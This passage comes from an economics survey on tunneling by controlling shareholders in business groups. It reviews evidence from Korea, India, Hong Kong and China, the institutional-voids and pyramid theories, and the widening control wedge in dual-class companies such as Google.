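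Joh (2003), in *Corporate governance and firm profitability*, examined the years before the crisis using 5,829 Korean companies required to have outside audits between 1993 and 1997. After accounting for industry and other characteristics, companies were less profitable if they had less concentrated ownership or a larger gap between control and ownership. When a business group moved resources from one company to another, it often wasted them.

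Joh measured profits instead of share prices, so this evidence doesn't depend on investors' fears. It also covers many unlisted companies. But in Western Europe, Bennedsen and Nielsen found no clear difference in operating performance between companies with and without a wedge. Joh's results, however, make the crisis a less reliable test. If Korean companies with a wedge were already less profitable in 1996, they were less able to absorb losses in 1998, and their shares might have dropped further even if their controllers took no more than before.

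Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012) used the recovery as a further test in *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?* They reasoned that if controlling shareholders take more when returns are low, they should take less when returns recover. They found that Asian companies with weaker governance lost more value in the crisis and gained more in the recovery, with a similar pattern in Latin America around Argentina's 2001 crisis.

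The rebound makes it less likely that these companies were simply bad businesses, since there is no reason to expect a bad business to recover faster than a good one. Debt could still explain both the fall and the rebound. Shares in a heavily indebted company fall more than others when the economy shrinks and rise more when it grows, whoever controls the company. A company with dollar debts also gains when the local currency recovers.

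### Weak law and the depth of the falls

Johnson, Boone and colleagues (1999), in *Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis*, compared the emerging-market countries that were open to foreign capital. Measures of corporate governance, especially protection for minority shareholders, explained the falls in currencies and stock markets better than standard macroeconomic measures did. They suggested that worse prospects may have led managers in weakly governed countries to take more from their companies, which made investors pay less for companies there.

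The argument is that weak law made the falls deeper once prospects had worsened. This can be true even though weak law can't explain the timing of the crisis, because these countries also had weak law during their years of fast growth.

The small number of countries is a bigger difficulty. Only about 25 emerging markets were open to foreign capital, and those with weak shareholder protection often had other problems, such as poor bank supervision or unstable governments. A regression with so few countries can't easily separate the effect of weak shareholder protection from the effects of these other problems. The comparison with macroeconomic measures also depends on which ones a researcher includes. A country's budget deficit may have mattered less in 1997 than the short-term foreign debt of its banks and companies.

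Even if shareholder protection was decisive, the result applies to controllers and managers in general, with or without a wedge. To test whether the wedge made the falls worse, researchers have to compare companies under the same law, as Baek and colleagues did in Korea.

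## Tracing transfers between companies of one group

A fall in a company's share price shows that investors expect less money from it, but not where the money went. Some economists have therefore tried to trace the money through company accounts and the terms of deals between companies with the same controller.

### What counts as tunneling

The word "tunneling" originally described owners stripping Czech companies of their assets, as if through an underground tunnel. Johnson, La Porta and colleagues (2000), in *Tunnelling*, applied it to controlling shareholders in any country, but excluded incompetence, jobs for relatives, unwise investments and resistance to a good takeover offer. The term is therefore narrower than private benefits of control, which include the pleasure of owning a newspaper.

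One way to tunnel is self-dealing, in which the company does business with its controller on terms that favor the controller. It might guarantee the controller's private loans, or leave a profitable opportunity for the controller to take. Self-dealing also includes outright theft.

The other way is to take a larger share of the company without moving its assets. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each, and the controller owns half of them. The company issues 100 new shares to the controller alone at $5 each. It is now worth $1,500, or $7.50 a share, so the minority's 50 shares have dropped from $500 to $375, and the controller has gained the $125 they lost.

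Volkswagen owned 75 percent of the car maker Audi when it bought out a small shareholder for 145 marks a share, a price based on its own valuation. Two weeks later, it paid a bank 220 marks a share for a 14 percent stake. Germany's supreme court refused to hear the small shareholder's complaint, reasoning that a controlling shareholder owed the minority no duty of loyalty.

Courts in rich countries have also accepted self-dealing. The Peronnet family controlled a French company, SARL Peronnet, and set up a second company that only the family owned. The second company bought land, borrowed to build a warehouse, leased it to SARL Peronnet, and repaid the loan from the rent. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that SARL Peronnet could have built the warehouse itself.

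The court ruled for the family, reasoning that SARL Peronnet's sales had grown, so the warehouse had a legitimate business purpose and the family had not acted solely for its own benefit. The court did not consider whether the rent was fair. Johnson and colleagues think that American and British courts would have been very suspicious of the lease unless the family could show that it resembled a deal between unrelated parties, for instance with an independent valuation.

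For each franc of excess rent, a family that owns 60 percent of SARL Peronnet would lose 60 centimes as a shareholder and collect the whole franc as the landlord, a net gain of 40 centimes. The family's gain per franc is its stake in the company that receives the money minus its stake in the company that pays.

A family's gain from a transfer therefore depends on its equity in the receiving company as well as the wedge in the paying company. A family with 10 percent of the equity in each of two companies gains nothing by moving money between them, however many votes it has in both. It gains when the money goes to a company in which it owns a larger share, such as a private firm or another group company.

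### Following one rupee

Lawsuits cover only the deals that somebody noticed and challenged, and accounts that look suspicious can have an innocent explanation. Kalyani Steels, an Indian company, had invested 1.97 billion rupees, more than two-thirds of its net worth, in other companies of its group. Those investments paid 14.5 million rupees in dividends in a year, a return of 0.7 percent. Its controllers may have been draining it, or the companies it invested in may have been young and needed to keep their profits.

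Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan, in *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), tested for transfers by examining what happens to a group's profits when one of its companies has a good year for reasons outside its control. Their test doesn't require finding the individual deals.

Suppose a family controls two companies and owns 10 percent of the equity in company L (for low) and 50 percent in company H (for high). Business improves in L's industry, and L should earn an extra rupee, which is 100 paise. If the rupee stays in L, the family's share is 10 paise. The family instead moves 30 paise to H, perhaps through a low-interest loan, and 12 of those 30 paise are lost in the transfer.

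| | Extra rupee arises in L | Extra rupee arises in H |
|---|---|---|
| L's reported profit | 70 paise more | No change |
| H's reported profit | 18 paise more | 1 rupee more |
| Wasted | 12 paise | Nothing |
| Family's share | 16 paise | 50 paise |
| Family's share without a transfer | 10 paise | 50 paise |

L's other shareholders lose 27 paise, H's other shareholders gain 9, and the family gains 6. If H earns the extra rupee, the family leaves it there, because each rupee moved to L would cost the family 50 paise and bring in at most 10.

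If families tunnel, the accounts should therefore show that group companies gain less from a good year in their own industry than independent companies do, with the largest shortfall where the family's stake is smallest. Group companies should also gain from good years in their affiliates' industries, especially when the family has a small stake in those affiliates. Most of that gain should go to companies in which the family has a large stake.

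The direction of the flow distinguishes tunneling from mutual insurance. Companies that insure each other would send money to whichever one needed it, including from H to L.

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each company and year, find the return on assets of all the other companies in the same industry, giving more weight to those with more assets.
2. Multiply that return by the company's own assets to predict its profit. If a company has assets of 2 billion rupees and the industry's return rises from 10 to 12 percent, its predicted profit rises from 200 to 240 million.
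3. Estimate how much the company's actual profit changes when its predicted profit changes by one rupee.
4. Add up the predicted profits of the other companies in its group, and estimate how much of a change in those reaches the company.

The estimates compare each company with itself in other years, so permanent differences between companies, such as better managers, can't produce the result. Bertrand and colleagues used 18,600 yearly records of Indian companies from 1989 to 1999, including 7,521 from group companies. They assumed the family fully controlled every company in its group, so a smaller equity stake always meant a wider wedge.

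The stakes were hard to measure because Indian law did not require companies to disclose stakes held through other companies. Bertrand and colleagues used the shares held by directors, who are often the family's relatives and friends, and, as a check, the shares held by small outside investors. Neither measure counts stakes held through other companies, an error that usually makes an effect harder to find.

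### What the Indian accounts showed

An extra rupee of predicted profit raised the actual profit of independent companies by 1.05 rupees and that of group companies by only 0.75. Each additional percentage point of directors' equity raised a group company's response by about 0.025 rupee, or 0.030 after allowing for differences in size and age. Within a group, the companies with the most and the least directors' equity differed by an average of 15 points, so the shortfall relative to independent companies would more or less disappear where directors owned the most.

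Independent companies complicate this result because they also responded more when their directors owned more, even though they have no affiliates to send money to. The effect was only 0.004 rupee per point in the simplest regression, but it rose to 0.019 after the adjustment for size and age. Nearly two-thirds of the effect in group companies might then have nothing to do with groups. The measure based on small outside investors doesn't have this problem, because it made a clear difference only in group companies.

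Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 61 percent of the missing money reappeared in other companies of the same group. They based this on the average group company, which earned 0.011 rupee more when the rest of its group was due an extra rupee, and on the average group size of about 15 companies. The remaining money may have been wasted or moved to private companies that were not in the data.

As expected, the money came from affiliates whose directors' equity was below the median for their group. An extra rupee in those affiliates raised a company's profit by 0.016 rupee, while an extra rupee in the other affiliates had no visible effect.

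The accounts are better evidence that money left the companies where the family's stake was small than that it reached those where its stake was large. The third of companies with the most directors' equity gained no more from their affiliates' good years than the other two-thirds. The single company at the top of each group did gain more, 0.020 rupee compared with 0.012 for the rest, but chance could easily explain the difference. When the money came from companies with little directors' equity, the top company gained 0.032 rupee and the rest 0.015, which is more suggestive but still imprecise.

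Bertrand and colleagues also looked at which part of profit was missing. They defined operating profit as sales minus the cost of materials, energy and wages, and called the rest of profit non-operating profit.

| Change for each extra rupee of predicted profit | Group companies | Independent companies |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 1.22 rupees more | 1.17 rupees more |
| Non-operating profit | 0.48 rupee less | 0.10 rupee less |

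The whole shortfall comes from the second row. Bertrand and colleagues pointed to items such as bad-debt write-offs, interest and one-time charges as the means of tunneling in Indian groups. A company could, for example, lend money to an affiliate and later write the loan off. They concluded that companies in a group did not tunnel mainly by selling goods to each other at false prices, since that would have reduced operating profit.

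But "non-operating" is a misleading name for this second part, which is whatever remains after materials, energy and wages. It therefore includes ordinary costs such as advertising and repairs. In group companies it averaged minus 18.6 percent of assets, far too much to consist only of unusual losses and charges. A company that spends heavily on advertising in a good year would show the same pattern as one that lends money to its owner's other firms.

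### Tunneling, or a different kind of business?

*A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups* (Siegel and Choudhury, 2012) argues that the test confuses tunneling with differences in what companies do. Some companies mostly resell finished goods, while others make more complex products from materials, which requires machines, energy, repairs and marketing. When demand rises, a reseller can just sell more, but a manufacturer's costs rise with its output. If group companies do more manufacturing than others in the same industry, they will keep less of each extra rupee even without tunneling.

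Indian group companies did differ in this way. They paid 5.4 percent of their sales in excise tax, which falls on manufacturing, while independent companies paid 3.2 percent. They got 10.4 percent of their sales from trading in finished goods, compared with 14.4 percent for independent companies. Their costs also rose more in good years:

| Extra spending for each extra rupee of predicted profit | Group companies | Independent companies |
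|---|---|---|
| Power, fuel and water (manufacturers only) | 15.7 paise | 6.1 paise |
| Marketing | 5.5 paise | 2.3 paise |
| Repairs (manufacturers only) | 1.8 paise | 0.7 paise |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4 paise | 2.4 paise |
| Provisions, mainly for bad debts | 7.8 paise | 2.4 paise |

The differences add up to about 23 paise, which would be most of the 30 paise that Bertrand and colleagues found missing. The sum is only a rough guide because the rows cover different sets of companies. Two of the rows also fit the argument badly. Bertrand and colleagues had already subtracted energy, the largest row, from operating profit, and group companies showed no shortfall there. Provisions for bad debts are a natural place to hide a loan that an affiliate is not expected to repay.

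Siegel and Choudhury illustrate their argument with two coal companies in West Bengal: Gujarat NRE Coke, which is independent, and Himadri Chemicals, which belongs to a group. In 2002 their sales were nearly equal, but Gujarat NRE's profit was 17 percent of sales and Himadri's was 5 percent. Two years later the figures were 47 and 4 percent. Under the profit-shock test, Himadri's weak response would count as a sign of tunneling. Himadri, however, made a range of chemicals from coal tar and spent 5 to 7 percent of its sales on energy, while Gujarat NRE made a single product and spent 1 percent or less.

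Siegel and Choudhury offer the example as an illustration, not as proof. It shows how different two companies in the same official industry can be, but energy accounts for only 4 of the 12 points separating their profit margins in 2002, and 7 of the 43 points in 2004.

### Does the original finding survive?

Siegel and Choudhury also had better data. In the 1990s, the database that both studies used removed the entire history of any company that failed, lost its independence or stopped reporting for three years. Bertrand and colleagues had therefore studied survivors, perhaps without knowing it, and did not say so. The provider later restored the missing companies and added others. Siegel and Choudhury had about 48,000 records for the same years, 1989 to 1999, and 141,000 for the period up to 2008.

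The table shows how much more or less than an independent company a group company gained from an extra rupee of predicted profit.

| Adjustment | Bertrand and colleagues, 1989–1999 | Siegel and Choudhury, 1989–1999 | Siegel and Choudhury, 1989–2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 rupee less | 0.14 more | 0.08 more |
| For size | 0.30 less | 0.29 less | 0.21 less |
| For size and age | 0.27 less | 0.24 less | 0.29 less |

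In the fuller data, the shortfall appears only after adjusting for company size. Some adjustment is sensible, because group companies are much larger than independent ones and larger companies respond more strongly to their industry. The adjusted estimates are close to the original ones.

These estimates deserve less confidence than the original study suggested. A company that does unusually well one year will often do so the next, so eleven yearly records of one company contain less information than single records of eleven companies. According to Siegel and Choudhury, the original study treated every record as independent. With the usual correction, the margin of error on the 0.29 figure for 1989 to 2008 becomes about twenty times as wide, and the true difference could plausibly lie between 0.87 rupee less and 0.28 rupee more.

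That range includes both zero and the original estimate of 0.30, so the data no longer show that group companies respond less than others, but they don't show that Bertrand and colleagues were wrong either. Siegel and Choudhury's claim that their work reverses the earlier finding is therefore too strong, and their claim that most Indian groups are honest would need a precise estimate close to zero.

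Some of their own regressions still show a shortfall. In one that includes foreign-owned and state-owned companies and adjusts for debt, exports, trading and excise tax, group companies gained 0.31 rupee less than independent ones, a statistically significant difference. When they added energy spending back to profit, the shortfall fell to 0.22 and was no longer significant. Higher energy bills would therefore explain less than a third of the original shortfall.

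The evidence on the family's stake has held up worst. Siegel and Choudhury obtained the old ownership records from another academic and found that group companies responded less when directors owned more, the opposite of the original result. But they had only 1,717 records of group companies, mostly from the largest firms, and usually a single year for each. In the 1990s, many Indian companies, including listed ones that were required to disclose their ownership, did so only when they wanted to. Because the ownership data are so poor, neither study provides much evidence on whether a wider wedge led to more tunneling.

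The explanation based on costs is also incomplete. It can explain why group companies gain little from their own good years, but not why they would gain from their affiliates' good years. Affiliates that supply one another might prosper together, which would produce that result without any tunneling. Siegel and Choudhury's estimates of such gains in listed group companies ranged from 0.008 to 0.028 rupee. These estimates are similar to or larger than the original 0.011, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

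The two studies also interpret share prices differently. Bertrand and colleagues found that companies with high market-to-book ratios gained more when they or their affiliates had a good year, and inferred that investors pay less for companies from which controllers take money. Siegel and Choudhury found part of the same pattern among companies valued more highly than others in their group, but thought it arose because the best-run companies make more of their opportunities, which would also explain their higher share prices.

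The Indian accounts are consistent with both extensive tunneling and none at all. The test is still useful, and Siegel and Choudhury call it the most rigorous and widely applicable method in its field. It requires industries in which companies do similar work, complete ownership records, and enough separate companies to give a precise answer.

### Deals with a date and a price

Korean researchers could study individual deals. In a merger or share sale between two companies of one group, the buyer, seller and date are public. Researchers can then use share prices to measure who gained and who lost in the few days around the announcement. Unrelated news has less time to affect prices in those few days than in the year-long comparisons from the Asian crisis.

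Suppose a chaebol company pays 12 billion won for an affiliate worth 10 billion, and the controlling family owns 10 percent of the buyer and 40 percent of the affiliate. The buyer's shareholders lose 2 billion won, of which the family bears 200 million. The affiliate's shareholders gain 2 billion, of which the family receives 800 million. The family gains 600 million won overall, although the deal looks like a mistake when only the buyer is considered.

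*Tunneling or Value Added?* (Bae, Kang and Kim, 2002) reports results that fit this example. When a chaebol company announced an acquisition, its share price fell on average, so its minority shareholders lost money. Its controlling shareholder gained on average, because the acquisition raised the value of other companies in the group.

A fall in the buyer's share price would prove little by itself, since managers anywhere can overpay for a company they want to run. The gain elsewhere in the group suggests tunneling, but it could also come from a rescue. If other affiliates had lent money to a failing company or guaranteed its debts, an acquisition that saved it would help them too. The buyer's minority shareholders would still be paying to benefit companies they didn't own.

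Chaebol companies also sell new shares and other securities privately to one another. Too high a price moves value from the buyer to the issuer, and too low a price moves it from the issuer to the buyer. A controller who owns different stakes in the two companies can set the price to favor the one in which they own more.

Baek, Kang and Lee (2006), in *Business Groups and Tunneling*, found that chaebol companies priced private securities offerings to benefit their controlling shareholders. When an issuer sold securities to an affiliate at a premium and the controlling shareholder stood to gain overall, the issuer's return in the few days around the announcement was 8.8 percentage points higher than that of other issuers, and the affiliate's return was 5.8 points lower than that of other buyers. Because issuers and buyers differ in size, the difference between these percentages doesn't measure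 the group's overall gain.

Baek and colleagues' study tests the theory more directly than the merger study does, because it takes account of whether the controller would profit from the deal. Managers who overpay for an affiliate's shares out of carelessness have no obvious reason to do so mainly when it benefits the family.

An earlier version of *Business Groups and Tunneling*, which covers offerings from 1989 to 2000, also separates healthy companies from weak ones. Chaebol companies that had performed well tended to sell their securities cheaply to affiliates. Successful companies that bought from struggling affiliates lost more than other buyers. Money therefore often flowed from strong companies to weak ones, which for the weak company is propping. Minority shareholders in the strong company lose the same amount whether the family wanted to enrich itself or to save an affiliate.

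Mergers and share offerings are rare, but affiliates may trade goods every day. In *Tunneling by Related-party Transactions*, Cho and Lim (2018) examined ordinary transactions between affiliates of Korean conglomerates. They found a statistically significant relation between controlling shareholders' cash-flow rights and their rates of earnings, which they interpret as a transfer of wealth through these transactions. A similar relation could arise without unfair prices if families choose to own more of the companies they expect to do well.

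### Hong Kong and China

In Hong Kong, listed companies have to announce large deals with their controlling shareholders, known as connected transactions. Cheung, Rau and Stouraitis (2006) compared these deals with similar ones between unrelated parties. Companies that announced connected transactions had negative returns on average, and their returns were significantly lower than those of companies that announced deals with unrelated parties. There was only limited evidence that the companies with connected transactions had traded at a discount beforehand, so investors had probably not allowed for the deals in the price they paid.

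Chinese controlling shareholders used a cruder method, having listed companies lend them money. Jiang, Lee and Yue (2010) documented that they took billions of yuan this way from hundreds of companies between 1996 and 2006. The loans appeared on the balance sheet as "other receivables", an item that normally covers minor sums owed to a company by people other than its customers. A researcher can read the amount from the accounts without estimating what profit should have been or how investors reacted.

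The comparison in Hong Kong and the loan balances in China are strong evidence that controllers take money, but on their own they don't establish that controllers with small equity stakes take more than those with large ones. A controller who owns 70 percent of a company still gains 30 cents from each dollar moved to a private firm he wholly owns, so tunneling can occur with no wedge. The merger study's average results also show only who gained, not how the gain varied with the controller's stake.

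The Indian test, the study of private offerings and Cho and Lim's work include the controller's equity, but none of them varies control separately from equity, so they test the incentive to move money, not the effect of extra votes. Kim, Lee and Park write in their review of research on business groups that economists attribute the groups' loss of value mainly to the wedge, and they cite the Indian test and both Korean deal studies among their sources. Those three studies support the narrower claim that controllers sometimes move value between their companies at the expense of minority shareholders. In the Korean share offerings, controllers did so where their own stakes made it profitable.

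## Business groups where markets and courts are weak

A controller who can move money between companies can take value from minority shareholders, but can also keep a sound company alive when no bank will lend to it. Some economists therefore see business groups mainly as a substitute for markets that work badly. Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu made this case in 1997 and called the missing markets "institutional voids".

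Khanna told the Indian newspaper DNA that a void exists when a country has only rudimentary ways of bringing buyers and sellers together. They may be unable to find each other, or they may not trust each other because contracts are hard to enforce. Khanna, Palepu and Sinha point out that poorer countries have less skilled intermediaries, such as auditors and recruitment firms, and weaker legal systems than rich countries.

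A newcomer will struggle to open a cement plant in a country where banks can't check a borrower's accounts, few people have managed a factory, and courts won't help a customer who receives bad cement. A family that already controls a steel mill and a truck maker can pay for the plant out of the mill's profits. Economists call this movement of money inside a group an internal capital market. The family can also send over a manager from the truck maker and sell the cement under a name that customers know. Customers have reason to trust the name, because a scandal over cement would also hurt the family's sales of steel and trucks. Groups can share staff and knowledge more broadly, too. The Korean group Hyundai, for example, set up a training center for technical staff that all its companies could use.

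None of this requires a wedge, since a family that owned every share could do the same, and so could one big company with several divisions. Khanna and Yafeh (2005) admit in their research review, *Business Groups in Emerging Markets*, that it is unclear why so many diversified businesses in poorer countries are organized as separate companies with their own outside shareholders.

### Which groups do better

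If groups fill the gaps left by weak institutions, their companies should do better than independent ones where markets are poor. Khanna and Palepu (2000), in *Is Group Affiliation Profitable in Emerging Markets?*, tested this by comparing companies in diversified Indian groups with independent companies. Performance, measured by both company accounts and share prices, fell as a group spread into more industries and rose again only once diversification passed a certain level. A group with a few businesses may have all the drawbacks of a group, including opportunities for tunneling, without enough spare managers and cash to make up for them.

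In many emerging markets, large diversified groups have close ties to the government, which may also explain the success of the most diversified ones. Khanna and Yafeh stress that researchers can't easily tell whether such a group does well because it makes up for weak markets and courts or because officials favor it.

Their own figures for twelve emerging markets give the theory mixed support. Group companies had higher and steadier profits than other companies in Brazil, Israel and the Philippines. In Chile, India and Mexico their profits were higher but less steady, and in the other six countries they were lower but steadier. Many of these differences were not statistically significant. They also didn't match differences in the quality of institutions. Israel and the Philippines showed the same pattern, although courts enforce contracts fairly well in Israel and badly in the Philippines.

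The evidence on finance inside groups is weaker than its frequent mention by economists suggests. Khanna and Yafeh tested whether group companies insure one another against bad years. They found clear signs of this in Korea, weaker signs in Thailand and Taiwan, and little elsewhere. Insurance was no more common where financial markets were less developed. However, they cite a working paper in which Gopalan, Nanda and Seru found that Indian groups helped member companies in financial distress.

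Such propping isn't always a good use of money. Khanna and Yafeh describe a study of Korean groups in which Shin and Park argued that internal capital markets funded too much investment by companies with weak prospects. Khanna and Palepu's survey of groups in Chile and India suggested that the groups' benefits came more from product and labor markets than from finance.

### Using one company's cash to found the next

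*A Theory of Pyramidal Ownership and Family Business Groups* (Almeida and Wolfenzon, 2005) explains why a family might choose a pyramid even if it has no need to separate votes from cash flow. In the model, a family owns a fraction *a* of company A, which has saved cash *c*. The family can now found company B, which needs an investment *i* and will bring in revenue *r*. The family can divert a share *d* of that revenue, and *d* is larger where the law is weak.

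The family could set up B itself, using its share of A's cash (*ac*) and money from selling shares in B. Or it could set up B through A, which creates a pyramid and makes all of A's cash available. Almeida and Wolfenzon assume the family can sell shares without votes, so it fully controls B in both cases.

Investors will pay no more for B than the revenue that the family leaves in it, (1 − *d*)*r*. If this is more than *i*, B is a good investment for its shareholders, and the family founds it alone to avoid sharing the gain with A's other shareholders. If it is less than *i*, B loses money for its shareholders, and the family has A found it so that others bear part of the loss. Compared with founding B alone, the pyramid changes the family's gain by

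(1 − *a*) × (*i* − (1 − *d*)*r*).

Suppose the family owns 40 percent of A, which has $100 million in cash. B costs $100 million and will bring in $120 million.

| Share of revenue the family can divert | Left for B's shareholders | Family's gain if it founds B alone | Family's gain if A founds B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $108 million | $20 million | $15.2 million |
| 30% | $84 million | $20 million | $29.6 million |
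| 60% | $48 million | None, because it can raise only $88 million | $51.2 million |

In the middle row, A spends $100 million on a company worth $84 million to its shareholders. The family bears $6.4 million of the $16 million loss but diverts $36 million, while A's other shareholders bear the remaining $9.6 million. In the last row, the family's $40 million and the $48 million from new investors don't cover the cost, so B can exist only in a pyramid.

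If investors foresee this when they buy shares in A, the family bears the cost, as in Jensen and Meckling's model. The family may still keep the option of a pyramid open, because B is worth more in total than it costs and might otherwise never exist. But investors may not foresee a pyramid that is built decades later. The first company of Italy's Pesenti group, for example, dates from 1865, but the family didn't begin building its pyramid until 1945.

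### Low value that the pyramid did not cause

In this model, families use pyramids for their less profitable projects, so companies in pyramids are worth less than others from the start. For example, a family that can divert 30 percent of revenue might start two companies that cost $100 million each. One will bring in $160 million, which leaves $112 million for shareholders, so the family founds it directly. The other will bring in $120 million, which leaves $84 million, so the family puts it in a pyramid. Their market-to-book ratios are 1.12 and 0.84. A researcher who compared them would find a pyramid discount of 25 percent, although each company's ratio would be the same in either structure.

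Almeida and Wolfenzon also study a version of their model in which diversion is costly and a family with less equity diverts more. The family must sell more shares to fund a weak project, which leaves it with a small stake and more reason to divert. The weak project therefore causes both the wide wedge and much of the low value. When a family chooses a pyramid in this version, it would have held an even smaller stake and diverted more if it had founded the company directly.

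This seriously challenges the value comparisons from East Asia and Europe, but it doesn't show that the wedge is harmless. The family's small stake still increases diversion, as in the model by La Porta and colleagues. Pyramids can also destroy value directly. If company A has a lot of cash, the family may make B bigger than it should be, because A's other shareholders bear part of the cost. The theory also doesn't explain why the European discount was larger for dual-class companies than for pyramids.

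Almeida and Wolfenzon cite several studies that found many pyramids with a small wedge, which suggests that families don't build pyramids only to separate votes from equity. In Chile, controlling shareholders had on average 57 percent of the cash-flow rights in their pyramid companies. In Canada, they had 32 percent of the cash-flow rights and 42 percent of the votes. In 69 percent of German pyramid companies, the controller could have had the same control by holding shares directly.

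Italian families could separate control from ownership without a pyramid, because the law let a company issue half its capital as non-voting shares. A family with half the voting shares would then own a quarter of the capital, and so control four euros of capital for each euro of its own. Companies in the De Benedetti group averaged 10.3 euros and those in the Agnelli group 8.9, so these families did gain extra control from their pyramids. The average was only 3.7 for the Berlusconi group and just under 2 for Pirelli, but a group with a low average may still have a company at the bottom of its pyramid with a wide wedge.

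The theory also predicts that families add companies after their existing ones have done well, because that is when they have cash. Italian groups tended to make acquisitions when they were large and rich in cash. In Canada, companies with a low Tobin's q were more likely to belong to a pyramid, which is consistent with families putting weaker businesses there, but joining the group could also have lowered their value. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to know what a company was worth before the family placed it in the pyramid, which they can determine with the help of Korean ownership records.

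### Do groups fade as markets improve?

If groups exist because markets are missing, their advantage should shrink as markets develop. It did shrink in Chile over a decade of economic reform. In Korea, chaebol companies traded at a premium to other companies until the early 1990s and at a discount from about 1994, but a study using a different method found a premium between 1998 and 2001. The causes of the decline are also unclear, because founders were handing their companies over to their children at about the same time as the economy opened up.

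India doesn't fit the prediction as well. Kali and Sarkar (2005) found that investors still valued group companies more highly than independent ones ten years into the country's reforms. Siegel and Choudhury found that Indian groups had become larger and more diversified since liberalization, and pointed out that earlier theories predicted the opposite.

*Business Groups, Concentration and Market Power in India* (Commander, Estrin and colleagues, 2026) follows India's 25 largest family groups from 2000 to 2020. It divides the economy into 209 industries and counts how many each group operated in.

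| Industries in which the group operated | 2000–01 | 2009–10 | 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 25 groups | 14 | 26 | 27 |
| Tata | 43 | 67 | 69 |
| Reliance | 17 | 55 | 63 |
| Adani | 5 | 27 | 38 |
| UB | 11 | 15 | 9 |

Most of the expansion came before 2010, during a boom in corporate lending. The combined revenues of the 25 groups rose from 11 percent of India's GDP to 20 percent in 2012, then fell back to 15 percent in 2020. (GDP counts only the value that each company adds, so the groups' share of the economy is smaller than these figures suggest.)

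Commander and colleagues chose the groups by their size in 2019–20 and then looked back, which somewhat exaggerates the growth because it favors groups that had grown. Eight of the 25 largest groups in 2000–01 had dropped off the list ten years later. Even so, it seems unlikely that large groups as a whole were declining.

Supporters of the voids theory could reply that Indian courts and labor markets had not improved enough, or that liberalization gave groups more new businesses to found. Khanna and Palepu's survey did find more group activity after reforms in both Chile and India. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute, because if groups can either shrink or grow as markets improve, their size is little evidence of why they exist. A better test would measure a particular void, such as the time a court takes to enforce a debt, and check whether group companies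 lose their advantage where that void closes.

### Costs to everyone else

A group can also harm people who own none of its shares. Suppose an entrepreneur with no savings could run company B better than the family, bringing in $135 million instead of $120 million. If the entrepreneur could also divert 30 percent of that, investors would pay at most $94.5 million for a company that costs $100 million to set up. The entrepreneur can't raise enough money, so the family founds B instead and the country is $15 million poorer than it could have been. Share prices don't reflect this loss because the entrepreneur's company was never founded.

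The loss in this example is due to weak law, not to the group. The law lets whoever controls a company divert so much that a newcomer can't raise money, so without the family nobody would found B. A group itself does harm if it makes outside finance scarcer or helps keep the law weak.

Khanna and Palepu's *Emerging Market Business Groups, Foreign Investors, and Corporate Governance* found that Indian group companies in the early 1990s were less likely than other companies to attract foreign institutional investors. Groups with fewer financial dealings between their own companies attracted more of these investors. The internal loans that are supposed to make up for a poor capital market may therefore also keep outside capital away.

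Almeida and Wolfenzon mention other economists who argue that groups lobby against financial reform, and that inheritance passes control to heirs who are not the best people to run the companies. The families that control groups have a motive to lobby, since they lose their advantage over a talented newcomer once the newcomer can raise money. But groups may also help poor regions. Khanna and Yafeh describe a study by Fisman and Khanna, who found that group companies were more likely than other Indian companies to locate in the least developed states, possibly because a group can provide some of its own infrastructure.

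Groups might also use their size to charge higher prices. Commander and colleagues measured markups as the ratio of sales to variable costs and found that this ratio rose by 16 percent between 2013 and 2020 for the 25 groups combined. Over the same years, the groups' markups rose more in industries that became more concentrated, and this link was about eight times as strong for the groups as for other businesses.

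Most Indian industries were becoming less concentrated, however. The five largest businesses took at least 70 percent of revenue in 74 percent of industries in 2001, but in only 56 percent in 2020. When a group entered a new industry, it usually had less than 5 percent of the revenue five years later. Part of the rise in the combined markup may also come from a change in the groups' mix of businesses. Telecommunications has high fixed costs and low variable costs, so a group that expands into it will appear to have a higher markup even if it charges fair prices.

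Government policy makes it harder to say how much of this power comes from the group structure. India favored a limited number of groups between 1950 and 1980, and has more recently supported some as "national champions". A family that owned all the equity in its companies could also lobby for such favors and charge customers just as much.

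## Dual-class companies as they age

A family with a business group can widen its wedge by adding companies at the bottom of a pyramid. A founder with dual-class shares usually has only one company, where the wedge changes as people sell shares and the company issues new ones. Because the company goes public on a known date, researchers can check whether the founder's extra votes cost other shareholders more as the company ages.

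Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found that the share of American companies going public with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025. The recent ones are mostly venture-backed technology companies led by a founder. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, put the 2025 figure at over 40 percent, possibly because they counted some kinds of company that Adams and Ferreira left out.

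SpaceX, the rocket company, went public in June 2026 in the largest offering on record. Elon Musk owns about 42 percent of its equity and has more than 80 percent of the votes, according to Adams and Ferreira. For now, he bears about 42 cents of every dollar the company loses. But his shares, like Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta, carry ten votes each, so he could sell much of his stake and still keep control.

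### How the wedge widens

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that unequal votes may be worth having at first but do more harm as a company ages. A founder's leadership and vision matter most in the early years, before the company has carried out that vision. Founders also tend to reduce their equity after the company goes public, so they keep control while bearing less of the cost of a bad decision.

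Google is an example of this. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2022) calculated the two founders' combined votes and equity, and what these would have been in 2014 if only one kind of change had taken place. The ratios follow from their figures.

| Google's two founders | Votes | Equity | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 55.6% | 26.3% | 29.3 points | 2.1 |
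| 2014, if only the founders had sold ten-vote shares | 43.5% | 16.9% | 26.6 points | 2.6 |
| 2014, if only other holders had sold ten-vote shares | 71.8% | 26.3% | 45.5 points | 2.7 |
| 2014, if Google had only issued new one-vote shares | 53.2% | 21.7% | 31.6 points | 2.5 |
| 2014, actual | 55.7% | 13.9% | 41.8 points | 4.0 |
| 2018, actual | 51.1% | 11.3% | 39.8 points | 4.5 |

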